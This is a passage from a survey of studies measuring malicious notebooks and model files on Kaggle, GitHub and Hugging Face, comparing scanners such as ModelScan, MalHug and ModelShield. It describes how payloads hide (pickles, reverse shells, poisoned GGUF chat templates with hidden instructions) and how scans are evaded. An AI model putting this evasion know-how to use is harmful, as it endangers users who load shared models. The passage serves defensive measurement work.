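TruffleHog found more than 140 different working credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. NVIDIA reported them to Kaggle, which took steps to reduce the risk. The most common problem was unsafe loading of saved data, mainly pickles. The team found over 45,000 places where code loaded a pickle through one of three popular packages. Some notebooks loaded every file in a folder, so a single malicious pickle there would have run. Users also misspelt package names, such as "panda" for pandas. Someone who makes the same mistake when installing a package could get an attacker's typosquatted version.

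These findings measure how often notebooks contain careless mistakes, not how often they are malicious. An OpenAI key left in a notebook, for example, puts its owner's account at risk but not the reader's computer. The pickle figure shows how many places a malicious file could run, but the team found no notebook that loaded a pickle or model from a source an attacker could easily hijack. Such notebooks may be more common outside Kaggle, because Kaggle competitions usually provide the data. Carelessness can still help malicious notebooks spread, since anyone who finds a working GitHub key may be able to change the owner's other notebooks.

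In one check for malicious content, the team compared the web addresses in the files with Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites, and found none listed for malware or deception. This is mildly reassuring, because a notebook that sent readers to a well-known malware site would probably have shown up. But the check would miss a payload hosted on a respectable site, and the fake Privacy Filter model fetched its payload from an ordinary text-sharing site.

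*On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) similarly reports 7,039 "security violations" in notebook code, which the researchers found with Bandit, a tool that looks for weaknesses in Python programs. Bandit rated 73% as low severity and only 66 violations as high. The most common violation was the use of "assert", an ordinary command for checking that a condition holds. The researchers concluded that harmful reuse was not a severe problem, but by "harmful" they meant weak code, not code written to attack the reader.

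### A virus scan of 654 million files

The Stack v2 is a huge collection of public code for training AI models to program. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues scanned it for malware before training their own models (*Name of the Stack v2*, 2024). They used ClamAV, a free antivirus program, with additional signatures (patterns that identify known malware) from a group called SaneSecurity. They left out signatures that SaneSecurity considered likely to cause false alarms.

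The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000. Four types of file made up 72% of the total:

| Type of file | Files flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 13,281 |
| HTML (web pages) | 11,336 |
| JavaScript | 10,210 |
| VBScript (a Windows scripting language) | 7,947 |

Python, the language of most notebooks, was not among the ten languages with the most flagged files. The tenth had 547, so the scan flagged at most 547 of the collection's roughly 57 million Python files, or about one in 100,000.

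The scan covered notebooks too, but Lozhkov and colleagues did not count flagged notebooks separately. The overall rate cannot be used to estimate how many of GitHub's 11 million notebooks are malicious, because most of the flagged files were web pages, scripts for other systems and plain text.

A signature match is also weak evidence that a file is malicious. A plain text file can't run by itself, and a tutorial that quotes a malicious script or a researcher's collection of malware samples could match as easily as a real attack. Two of the ten most frequent signatures had "Spam" in their names, and a single signature for VBScript produced a fifth of all matches. The researchers do not report checking the flagged files by hand. They were cleaning training data, so a false alarm meant losing only one file out of hundreds of millions.

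A notebook that matches no signature isn't necessarily safe either, because signatures only match malware that somebody has already catalogued. A few new lines of Python that copy a user's Drive would probably not match any of them.

Removing near-duplicates may also have hidden some attacks. When several files were nearly identical, Lozhkov and colleagues kept only one, preferring the copy from the more popular repository. An attacker who copied a well-known notebook and added one harmful cell would often have produced such a near-duplicate. If the researchers removed duplicates before scanning, as the order of their account suggests, they would have discarded the malicious copy and scanned the harmless original.

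### How cells pass from notebook to notebook

Near-duplicates are extremely common among notebooks. Källén, Sigvardsson and Wrigstad (2021) studied 2.7 million notebooks they had collected from GitHub in spring 2019. They removed all spaces and line breaks from each code cell, computed a digital fingerprint of what was left, and looked for cells with matching fingerprints.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
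| Non-empty code cells with an exact copy in another notebook | 72.7% |
| Python cells with an exact or close copy | 79.7% |
| Notebooks in which every cell had an exact copy elsewhere | 50.0% |
| Notebooks with the same code cells, in the same order, as another notebook | 47.5% |

Many of these matches are coincidences. Half of the copied cells had at most two lines. The most common cell contained only the line that imports the package NumPy, which thousands of people would type without copying it from anyone. That cell appeared 63,049 times.

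Longer cells are better evidence of copying. The most common cell of at least four lines was part of a neural network assignment and had 4,846 copies. Several cells from one course, with the comment "DO NOT MODIFY ANYTHING IN THIS CELL", appeared about 1,400 to 3,800 times each. The largest groups of identical notebooks had 1,000 to 1,200 members, and many of these groups came from courses or tutorials.

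A harmful cell in a popular course template could therefore reach a thousand or more notebooks without further effort. A comment like the one above would help hide it, since students told not to change a cell have little reason to read it closely. Outside courses, people who copy individual cells choose the ones they need, so the attacker would do better to hide the payload inside a useful function.

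Källén and colleagues studied ordinary code, and nobody has tested whether harmful cells would spread the same way. Some people might notice a harmful cell and delete it. Matching cells also don't show who copied from whom, or whether the person who copied a cell ever ran it. The researchers excluded forks, the copies GitHub makes when a user clicks a button, so they missed one of the easiest ways to copy a notebook.

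Their method could help defenders who discover one malicious notebook search GitHub for exact copies of its harmful cell. The fingerprint of a cell's code stays the same when someone runs the notebook, unlike the fingerprint of the whole file. An attacker could defeat the search by changing a single character, and finding close copies takes far more computing. For the Python cells, finding them took a server with 128 processor cores more than six weeks.

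### No newer scan for malicious notebooks

A December 2026 search of arXiv and the web, excluding news reports, found no study that had scanned a large collection of notebooks for malicious code. The nearest recent work, *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, is the study of programming mistakes. It collected 8,647 notebooks from 376 active GitHub projects, chosen from the 1,000 with the most stars. An attacker's newly created repository would rarely have enough stars to be included.

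| Study | Sample | Test for malice | Manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 3.5 million Kaggle files | Web addresses only | Some |
| Lozhkov and colleagues | 654 million files, including notebooks | Signatures of known malware | None reported |
| Källén and colleagues | 2.7 million GitHub notebooks | None | The most common copied cells |
| *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* | 8,647 notebooks from popular projects | None | 230 bugs |

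### What a proper count would involve

Researchers at Leiden University have made such a count for another kind of shared code, programs on GitHub that demonstrate known software flaws. Security testers often download these programs, and some of the programs attack the tester. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) collected 20,423 different repositories of these programs. Like ordinary notebooks, the harmless ones routinely do things that look suspicious.

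The researchers' tool extracted web addresses, program files and disguised text from the repositories and checked many of these against services that track malicious files and sites. The services flagged 9.6% of the repositories. An experienced analyst then examined a random sample, which included 101 repositories that one of the services had flagged for a program file or web address. The analyst confirmed only 33 of those 101 as malicious. From this sample, the researchers estimated that about 2.5% of the whole collection was malicious.

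The group's earlier figure was much higher. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories are littered with malware* reports that the researchers had called 4,893 of about 47,300 repositories malicious, just over 10%. Manual review may not explain the whole drop, because the collections differ, but it shows how misleading a count of automatic warnings can be.

The analyst also checked 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged and found no attacks. However, if a random sample of *n* items contains no malicious ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3% for a sample of 100. The tool had left nearly 14,000 repositories unflagged, so about 400 of them could have been malicious, almost as many as the 508 in the estimate. El Yadmani and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound.

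The 2.5% can't be applied to notebooks, because security testers are unusually attractive targets. But the same approach could work, with some changes.

The first task would be to draw up a list of notebooks that doesn't favour popular projects. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), which studies a common mistake in testing models, did this by collecting all 107,603 notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. If one notebook in 10,000 were malicious, that collection would contain about 11. The study checked 100 notebooks by hand, which was enough to find a common mistake but would probably miss all 11 malicious notebooks.

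A new study would have to save copies of repositories quickly. By March 2025, about 7,850 of the 92,602 repositories (including duplicates) that El Yadmani and colleagues had originally downloaded were no longer online.

The researchers would then need a definition of "malicious" that covers only harmful code the author included deliberately and without telling the user. This excludes careless code, openly labelled demonstrations and bait pages, which the study could count separately. The study should also report both the number of malicious files and the number of different payloads, since one payload in a course template could appear in a thousand files.

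Next, the researchers would run the notebooks on isolated machines that held fake keys and a fake Drive. A notebook that sent one of these keys to an unknown server would be strong evidence of an attack. But most old notebooks don't work. Källén and colleagues cite a study of about 864,000 notebooks in which only 24% ran without an error. The system would therefore have to continue after a cell failed, or it would miss any payload further down. It could still miss a payload that runs only on Colab or whose download address no longer works.

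Finally, analysts would review the flagged notebooks and a random sample of the others, ideally without knowing which were which. The estimate would be:

**share malicious = (F × f + U × u) / (F + U)**

F is the number of flagged notebooks, and f is the share of them that the analysts confirm as malicious. U and u are the same quantities for unflagged notebooks.

Suppose the tools flagged 2,000 of the 107,603 notebooks and the analysts confirmed that 20 were malicious. If they also checked 1,000 unflagged notebooks and found no malicious ones, they would estimate that about 0.02% of all the notebooks were malicious. But as many as 0.3% of the unflagged notebooks could still be malicious. That would mean more than 300 undetected malicious notebooks and a true share of about 0.3%, more than 15 times the estimate.

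Checking more unflagged notebooks by hand would narrow this range only slowly. Testing the tools on notebooks known to be malicious would take less work and show what they miss. The security company Datadog ran a similar test for El Yadmani and colleagues with 49 repositories from a real campaign. No such collection of malicious notebooks exists, so researchers would have to write harmless imitations of attacks like Piazza's, and the tools might do better on these than on real attacks.

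## Scans of model hubs: how many models are malicious

Researchers have scanned model hubs many times. Among the scans that found any malicious models, the calculated rates range from about 0.15 to about 3,700 per 100,000 models, a roughly 24,000-fold difference. Most of this difference is because the researchers looked for different things and counted different things as malicious.

### Models that can run code

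The highest figures come from Protect AI, a company that sells security tools for machine learning. Its free tool ModelScan is a static scanner, which reads a model file without running it and looks for potentially dangerous functions. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that a scan of over 400,000 Hugging Face models found 3,354 (about 840 per 100,000) that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of those models as unsafe.

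Many of these models may be harmless. Keras, a machine learning framework, lets developers put their own functions into a model as a "Lambda layer", and ModelScan flags any model that has one. Protect AI names a few suspicious cases, such as an account called facebook-llama that apparently imitated Meta, and a model called sentimentcheck with a Lambda layer that downloaded and ran a program. But the company doesn't say how many of the 3,354 models were like this.

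In October 2024 Protect AI began scanning models for Hugging Face, which shows the resulting warnings on model pages. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per model. If each flagged model had its own repository, about 3,700 of every 100,000 repositories contained one.

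That is more than four times the earlier rate, but the company had also added more file formats and more kinds of problem to its checks. It treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is sensible for a bank deciding which models its staff may load, but it means that the figure of 51,700 models is not a count of attacks.

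### Models with a harmful payload

JFrog scans new Hugging Face models several times a day. In 2024, its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". It doesn't give the number of models scanned, so there is no way to calculate a rate from the count. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% of the 100 opened a reverse shell and 95% were PyTorch models.

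JFrog also writes that most payloads that look malicious come from researchers or people hoping for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. One such payload opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog removed false alarms from its count of 100, but it is unclear whether it also removed all of these demonstration payloads.

The model that JFrog examined most closely, goober2 from the user baller423, is hard to classify. It opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, so a researcher may have made it. Another user, star23, then published models with nearly the same payload, at least one with a warning not to download it. JFrog argues that researchers shouldn't publish payloads that connect to a real address. JFrog connected a honeypot to the attacker's server to see what the attacker would do, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later.

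It is also unclear whether researchers made the two nullifAI models reported in 2025. One was called ballr7, which resembles the earlier names. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the two models had apparently been online for more than eight months before anyone noticed them. If researchers made them, they left working reverse shells in public for all that time.

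In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) counted star23's ten models as malicious. They found them with MalHug, a tool that ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. It covered all 705,991 models that the researchers could access in July 2024.

Like other static scanners, MalHug first looks for risky functions. It then extracts the code that a file would run and traces how data moves through it. For example, code that reads the computer's settings and passes them to a network request may be stealing information. MalHug also searches for known patterns of harmful code. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

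The search for risky functions gave 4,639 results in models and datasets, and 91% of these were uses of getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels getattr as unsafe, but the researchers found no malicious uses of it. After the later steps, they were left with 91 malicious models, or 12.9 per 100,000.

Even the 91 include some proofs of concept, so the rate of real attacks must have been lower. The researchers' main example of a suspicious pickle comes from an account called MustEr, and JFrog says its own team uploaded another model from that account. One research group can therefore count another's experiments in its results.

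MalHug also checked 176,386 datasets. Some datasets come with a loading script, a Python file that prepares the data, and at the time Hugging Face's software ran this script by default. MalHug found nine malicious scripts, or 5.1 per 100,000 datasets. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another sent the attacker the victim's user name, system details and a list of running programs. Hugging Face was planning to run such scripts only if users set the custom-code flag.

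Most of the malicious models and scripts dated from the later part of the period from March 2022 to June 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks were increasing, but the pattern may also have arisen because people were uploading more models of every kind and Hugging Face had had more time to remove the older malicious ones.

### How ModelShield watches a model run

A static scanner has to guess what a function will do. ModelShield, the tool that Ali and Case built, runs the model and records what happens:

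1. It identifies the file format and chooses one of five prepared sets of software to load the model.
2. It loads the model in a separate process and, if the format allows, gives it an invented input, such as a random image or a piece of text.
3. It records system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it wants to open a file, start another program or use the network.
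4. It labels each call with the loading or inference step that caused it, and passes the label on to any new process that the model starts.
5. It compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

The labels matter because loading an ordinary model can cause thousands of system calls, most of them from the machine learning software itself. Ali and Case cite an earlier tool that also monitored system calls but couldn't separate the model's activity from everything else. About 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

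Most of the patterns describe a sequence of actions. To detect the theft of a login key, for example, ModelShield looks for a program that reads the key, connects to an outside address and then sends data over that connection. It also checks that the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read. Without such checks, it could wrongly flag a model that reads a settings file and separately downloads its weights.

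ModelShield would miss attacks that fit none of its patterns, so Ali and Case gave the language model GPT-5.5 the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one more model with hidden code and also raised some false alarms. The hidden code ran "touch", a command that creates an empty file or updates a file's date. Ali and Case added a pattern for it and counted the model as malicious, although this command does no real damage. They evidently do not strictly apply their rule that a malicious model must do something harmful.

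ModelShield detects only what happens during the test. It can miss a payload that waits for a particular input or date, needs a package that the test machine lacks, or works only on Windows. It usually doesn't flag reading a private file as theft unless the program then does something with the contents. Ali and Case also limited each file to 5 GB and each test to five minutes. The formats they list don't include GGUF, so ModelShield would not have caught the models from Mir2k and timdedid.

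### What ModelShield found on Hugging Face

Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models that users had uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, or 39 per 100,000, but they describe only two as real-world malware. Most of the others were visibly tests of security scanners.

| Feature | Models, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Name contains "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) | 31 |
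| No downloads when ModelShield found it | 35 |
| Hugging Face had flagged every malicious file in it | 6 |
| Still online in September 2026 | 29 |

Seven accounts uploaded 28 of the 41 models, and one of them uploaded nine. Bug bounties probably explain part of this. Since October 2024 huntr, a bounty programme that Protect AI uses, has invited people to report "Model File Vulnerabilities", and it received over 200 reports in about the first six months. One of the 41 models has "mfv" in its name, which may well stand for the same phrase. Paying people to find gaps in scanners improves the scanners, but it can also increase the number of malicious models that the next scan finds.

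One of the two real malware samples was the fake Qwen2 pickle from March 2026 that opened a reverse shell. Its description listed a size of about 300 MB, but the file was only about 10 KB. It had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of Ali and Case's report. Amazon, whose cloud hosted the attacker's server, also took action.

The other sample, test-lora-weights, imitated a small add-on for an existing model. Loading it sent the names of the user and the computer, the machine's list of accounts and its environment variables to outside servers. When ModelShield found it, Hugging Face had already flagged it and nobody had downloaded it. It was still online in September.

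Even these two cases are uncertain, because security testers could have made either model. The fake Qwen2 model came from an account called LQCTestingSpace, and the other model has "test" in its name. Both are still worth counting as malware, because a victim would have lost control of a computer or private data.

Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August. It scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, or about 47 per 100,000. They again describe two of these as real malware. One was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and started a command shell when loaded. The other was disguised as a Llama model, searched the victim's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell.

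ModelShield detected the fake MiniLM within an hour of its upload, by which time the model already had 126 downloads. An unknown model is unlikely to attract that many people so quickly, so automated tools probably made most of these downloads. Among the first 41 models, a scanner test had the most downloads, at 192, well ahead of the fake Qwen2 model.

If the two runs did not overlap, Ali and Case found four pieces of real malware among 329,164 models, or about 1.2 per 100,000. With only four cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3 per 100,000, and ModelShield may have missed other malware.

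### What an empty scan of Kaggle means

Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, which hosts models as well as notebooks. They found nothing malicious on either site. To judge what this means, we can ask how many malicious models they would have found if these sites were like Hugging Face. For Kaggle, the number is:

**10,000 × 41 / 105,000 ≈ 3.9**

For real malware alone, it is much smaller:

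**10,000 × 2 / 105,000 ≈ 0.19**

The table gives the same calculation for both sites. The last two rows show how often a scan of this size would find nothing if malicious uploads were independent.

| | ModelScope | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious models expected at Hugging Face's rate | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| Real malware expected at Hugging Face's rate | 0.57 | 0.19 |
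| Chance of finding no malicious models | Far below 1% | 2% |
| Chance of finding no real malware | 56% | 83% |

ModelScope and Kaggle therefore probably have fewer malicious models of the kind ModelShield detects. The evidence is a little weaker than the percentages make it look, because one person often uploads several malicious models. If the person who uploaded nine of the 41 models had chosen Kaggle instead, the comparison would have looked quite different. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people who test scanners upload their work to Hugging Face, where scanners check it automatically.

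We can learn almost nothing about real attacks from a scan this small. Even if Kaggle had as much real malware as Hugging Face, five out of six scans like it would find none. ModelScope isn't free of attackers, since the person behind the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency had accounts there a few months later.

### Scans of GGUF files

The malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face hid instructions in their chat templates, and two also contained a hidden program. Two large studies have looked for this kind of attack.

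In *Trust at Inference Time*, a January 2026 study for the data analysis company Splunk, Hodgkinson examined the templates in GGUF model files. At the time, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Downloading every file in full would have taken too long, so Hodgkinson fetched only about the first 20 MB of each, which contains the template. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates to inspect.

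Hodgkinson treated a template as concerning if it differed significantly from the one shown on the model's page, especially if it added instructions that the page didn't mention. He found no malicious templates. The differences he found had ordinary explanations, such as an uploader adapting the template to other software.

Fifty templates is surprisingly few, given that Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files three months later. Much of the difference may come from how the two studies decided which templates were the same. But if Hodgkinson's method grouped templates that differed only slightly, it could also have grouped a poisoned template with the harmless one the attacker started from.

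Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found the five malicious models from Mir2k and timdedid, a rate of 0.15 per 100,000 repositories. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Among those, the rate was 2.2 per 100,000.

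Hugging Face almost certainly hosted more than the five malicious repositories that Faisal reports for the whole site. In September, 29 of the 41 models that Ali and Case had found were still online. Unless Hugging Face removed all 29 in the following weeks, Düzgün's scan covered some of them without counting them as malicious. Düzgün seems to have looked for poisoned templates and programs hidden in GGUF files, but not for harmful pickles.

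Hodgkinson's result and Düzgün's are compatible, because both of the attackers Düzgün found uploaded their models in late November 2026, ten months after Hodgkinson collected his data. Hodgkinson had concluded that poisoned templates were a plausible risk but that nobody was exploiting them yet, and he recommended repeating the check regularly.

### Why the rates differ

| Scan | Models covered | What counted | Found | Per 100,000 |
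|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 3,700 |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Over 400,000 | Functions able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | About 840 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 recent uploads | Harmful behaviour when run | 105 | 47 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 recent uploads | Harmful behaviour when run | 41 | 39 |
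| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | Harmful code, after manual review | 91 | 12.9 |
| Ali and Case, both runs | 329,164 recent uploads | Real malware only | 4 | 1.2 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Poisoned templates and hidden programs | 5 | 0.15 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Undisclosed instructions in templates | 0 | 0 |
| JFrog, 2024 | Not stated | Harmful payloads | About 100 | Unknown |

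The definition of "malicious" affects the reported rate most. In Ali and Case's first run, counting only real malware lowers the rate from 39 to 1.9 per 100,000 for the same models and tool. Protect AI's rates are far higher because they include models that could do harm but may never have been meant to.

The results also depend on which parts of a repository a scan examines. HiddenLayer analysed a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that carried its malware in a separate script, so a scan of model files alone would have missed one of the year's most visible attacks. Including the 201 model repositories that a single group of attackers used in the game-cheat campaign TechRadar describes would raise Düzgün's rate from 0.15 to 6.3 per 100,000.

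The scans also differ in the age of the models. Zhao's team and Düzgün scanned whatever was online at one time, after Hugging Face had removed some malicious models. Ali and Case scanned new uploads, usually within three weeks. If they had waited until September, 12 of their first 41 finds would have been gone, and the rate would have been 28 per 100,000 instead of 39. Ali and Case don't explain how they chose their models. The round totals suggest that they set a quota for each site, so the samples may not represent all uploads from those weeks.

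The rate of malicious models depends on which repositories are counted. About 133,000 of the repositories that Zhao and colleagues scanned contained no model, and leaving them out raises the rate from 12.9 to 15.9 per 100,000. The effect is much greater for datasets, because only 6,578 of the 176,386 had a loading script. The nine malicious scripts amount to 5.1 per 100,000 datasets, or 137 per 100,000 loading scripts.

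These rates don't measure the chance that a typical user will load a malicious model. People mostly download well-known models, whereas 35 of Ali and Case's first 41 had never been downloaded. But any scan would count the Privacy Filter copy as just one repository, even though it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. An estimate of the danger to users would have to give more weight to the models that people load, and download counts are too easy to inflate to be used for that weighting.

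### False alarms in a sample of 10,000

Ali and Case wanted to know what ModelShield had missed, so they ran four static scanners on 10,000 of their models: ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit. PickleScan is the tool that Hugging Face uses to check pickles. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, and the researchers examined these by hand. They confirmed eight as malicious:

**8 / 565 ≈ 1.4%**

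The other 557 warnings were false alarms, typically for functions that the models used for ordinary purposes. Rejecting every flagged model would have excluded about 70 harmless models for every malicious one, and counting all 565 as malicious would have overstated the number by the same factor.

ModelShield had detected five of the eight models. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their payloads could run, so they might have failed on many victims' computers too. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

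ModelShield detected five of the eight known malicious models, or about 63%, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. If 63% is right, the 41 malicious models it found in the full scan imply a total of about 66, or 62 per 100,000. The eight found among 10,000 models give a higher rate of 80 per 100,000. Only ModelShield checked the 9,435 models that no static scanner had flagged, so every tool may have missed a few more malicious ones.

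Ali and Case also compared the tools on the 41 malicious models from the first run. ModelScan caught 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. The comparison is unfair to these static scanners. ModelShield was certain to score perfectly because it had found all 41 models, and many of the models were made to evade one of the other tools, including several with "modelscan" in their names.

In Ali and Case's own figures, Fickling caught all 19 plain pickles among the 41 models, and ModelAudit caught every model in the other formats. This contradicts their statement that no other scanner detected some of the 41. Anyone who had used both scanners would have received a warning about each of the 41, along with a great many false alarms.

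### How the tools compared on the PickleBall test set

A fairer comparison uses files that somebody else collected. Ali and Case ran seven tools on the PickleBall test set, which other researchers published with a tool of the same name. The set contains 84 supposedly malicious files and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
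| PickleBall | Allows only the functions that a particular library needs | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Static scan | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static scan with a list of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static scan with a list of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Decodes the pickle's instructions | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Machine learning on the system calls made during loading | 84 | 252 |
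| ModelShield | Watches loading and inference for harmful behaviour | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious files. Most of these could not have hurt anyone. Besides the 23 that ran harmlessly, one had no payload and four were broken or needed a missing file. Of the 56 malicious files that could have done harm, ModelShield caught 47 at first and 52 after Ali and Case installed some missing packages. The remaining four needed Windows.

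By this measure, ModelShield caught 93% of the files that mattered. But Ali and Case decided which files mattered using the same rule as their tool, so the figure partly results from their definition. Someone who wants to keep every tampered file out of a company's systems would count all 84, and ModelShield would then do worse than ModelScan or PickleScan.

Fickling did badly here, and much worse than on the 41 models from Hugging Face, because it could not read PyTorch's archive format. DynaHug flagged every file, probably because its developers had trained it on models that generate text, and the test set contained many other kinds. ModelAudit often wrongly flagged ordinary weights as an attempt to exploit CVE-2026-24747, the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode.

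All 16 of ModelScan's false alarms came from getattr, a function that Zhao and colleagues had found in thousands of places without one malicious use. PickleScan raised the same 16. Removing getattr from the list would prevent them, but an attacker can use it to reach more dangerous functions, so the scanners' developers have some reason to keep it listed.

PickleBall instead controls which functions may run when a user loads a model. It blocked all 84 malicious files, but it also refused to load 51 of the harmless models, or one in five. A bank with a short list of approved models may accept this, but a student whose tutorial stops working would probably switch the protection off.

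As in the test of package scanners, malicious files are far more common in this test set than in real use. On this set, 82% of ModelScan's warnings were correct. Suppose that 80 models in 100,000 are malicious, the same rate as in the sample of 10,000, and that ModelScan performs equally well. It would catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 6,300 harmless models, so only about 1% of its warnings would be correct. The share of correct warnings might be higher in practice, because many models on a hub use formats that cause fewer false alarms than pickle.

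Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool. A static scanner can catch payloads that don't run during a test, and ModelShield can show which warnings involve real harm. Combining them also saves time. ModelShield takes about 18 seconds per model on average, compared with about 3 for ModelScan, so one copy of ModelShield would need about two days to test all 10,000 models in the sample. It would need less than three hours to test only the 565 that the static scanners had flagged. Testing only those would have confirmed five of the sample's eight malicious models automatically and left people to decide what to do about the other 560 warnings, three of which were correct.

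## Studies of custom code and security warnings

Most scans of model hubs examine model files, but some models also come with Python files. Loading software should run these only if the user sets the custom-code flag. In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues published a study of how many models need such code, what weaknesses it contains and what developers think of the flag. Their three attack scenarios also apply to notebooks.

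### How many models come with custom code

The researchers looked at every model repository on five platforms. They counted a repository if it had the tag "custom_code" or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading software looks for. OpenMMLab, a small collection of models mainly for analysing images, has its own loading software, so they counted all its repositories.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
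|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

In total, about 46,000 repositories have custom code. Some may not need the flag, because one of the file names, \_\_init\_\_.py, is common in ordinary Python projects. Others are probably duplicates. OpenCSG gained 3,863 custom-code repositories in August 2024, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites.

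The low share on Hugging Face may understate how often people encounter the flag. Developers write custom code mainly for new designs that the standard software can't load yet, and new models attract a lot of attention. Hugging Face gained 3,405 custom-code repositories in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and a record 4,898 that April, when Meta and Alibaba released new models. Siddiq and colleagues think most of this growth came from people publishing adapted versions, although their evidence is mainly the timing.

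### Common weaknesses in the code

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced function calls from the files that loading software opens first and found 67,009 files that could run during loading. They checked these with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which look for risky code, and with YARA, which searches for patterns found in known malware. The table shows the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found something.

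| Platform | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |

Most of the findings are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were uses of "assert", a harmless command that was also the most common finding in the study of notebook code. Another 11% were flagged as passwords written into the code. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit's password rules also flag variables with "token" in their names, and programmers who work on language models use that word for a piece of text. The same word may explain why 98% of CodeQL's findings on Hugging Face concerned unsafe ways of comparing secrets.

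Semgrep's findings are more relevant to attacks. On Hugging Face, 65% of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe loading of data, mainly pickles, and 19% involved running text as code. An attacker who controlled the data or the text could exploit these weaknesses. But a repository's author doesn't need them, because their own code already runs when the user loads the model.

### The search for malicious patterns

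YARA found matches in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches came from a rule that identifies a file format for 3D engineering drawings. The next most common rules look for signs of virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for virtual machines because security researchers use them to study it, but a match doesn't show that the code is harmful.

Siddiq and colleagues say in their results section that the matches fall short of clear evidence of malware, but they refer to "malicious code" in their conclusion. The results section is right, because they did not confirm that any of the repositories was malicious. They also ran four scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and found nothing in the code that could run during loading.

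This is weak evidence that the code was safe, since those scanners mainly examine model files. Hugging Face's scanners also missed the fake Qwen2 models, whose payload was in custom code. The study is a good measure of how much outside code can run when people load models, but it can't estimate how much of that code is malicious.

### What the platforms check

The researchers also compared the platforms' safeguards as of October 2025, using documentation and, where possible, source code.

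| Platform | Who can publish | Automatic scanning | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | Malware, pickles and leaked passwords, plus two outside scanners | On the site and during loading |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | After download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A question before loading |
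| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work the maintainers approve | None documented | None documented |

Hugging Face had by far the most safeguards of the five platforms. Its "verified" badge could still mislead people, because it confirms an organisation's identity but doesn't mean that anyone has checked its code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution to its 16 repositories, but this would hardly be feasible for two million. None of the platforms isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

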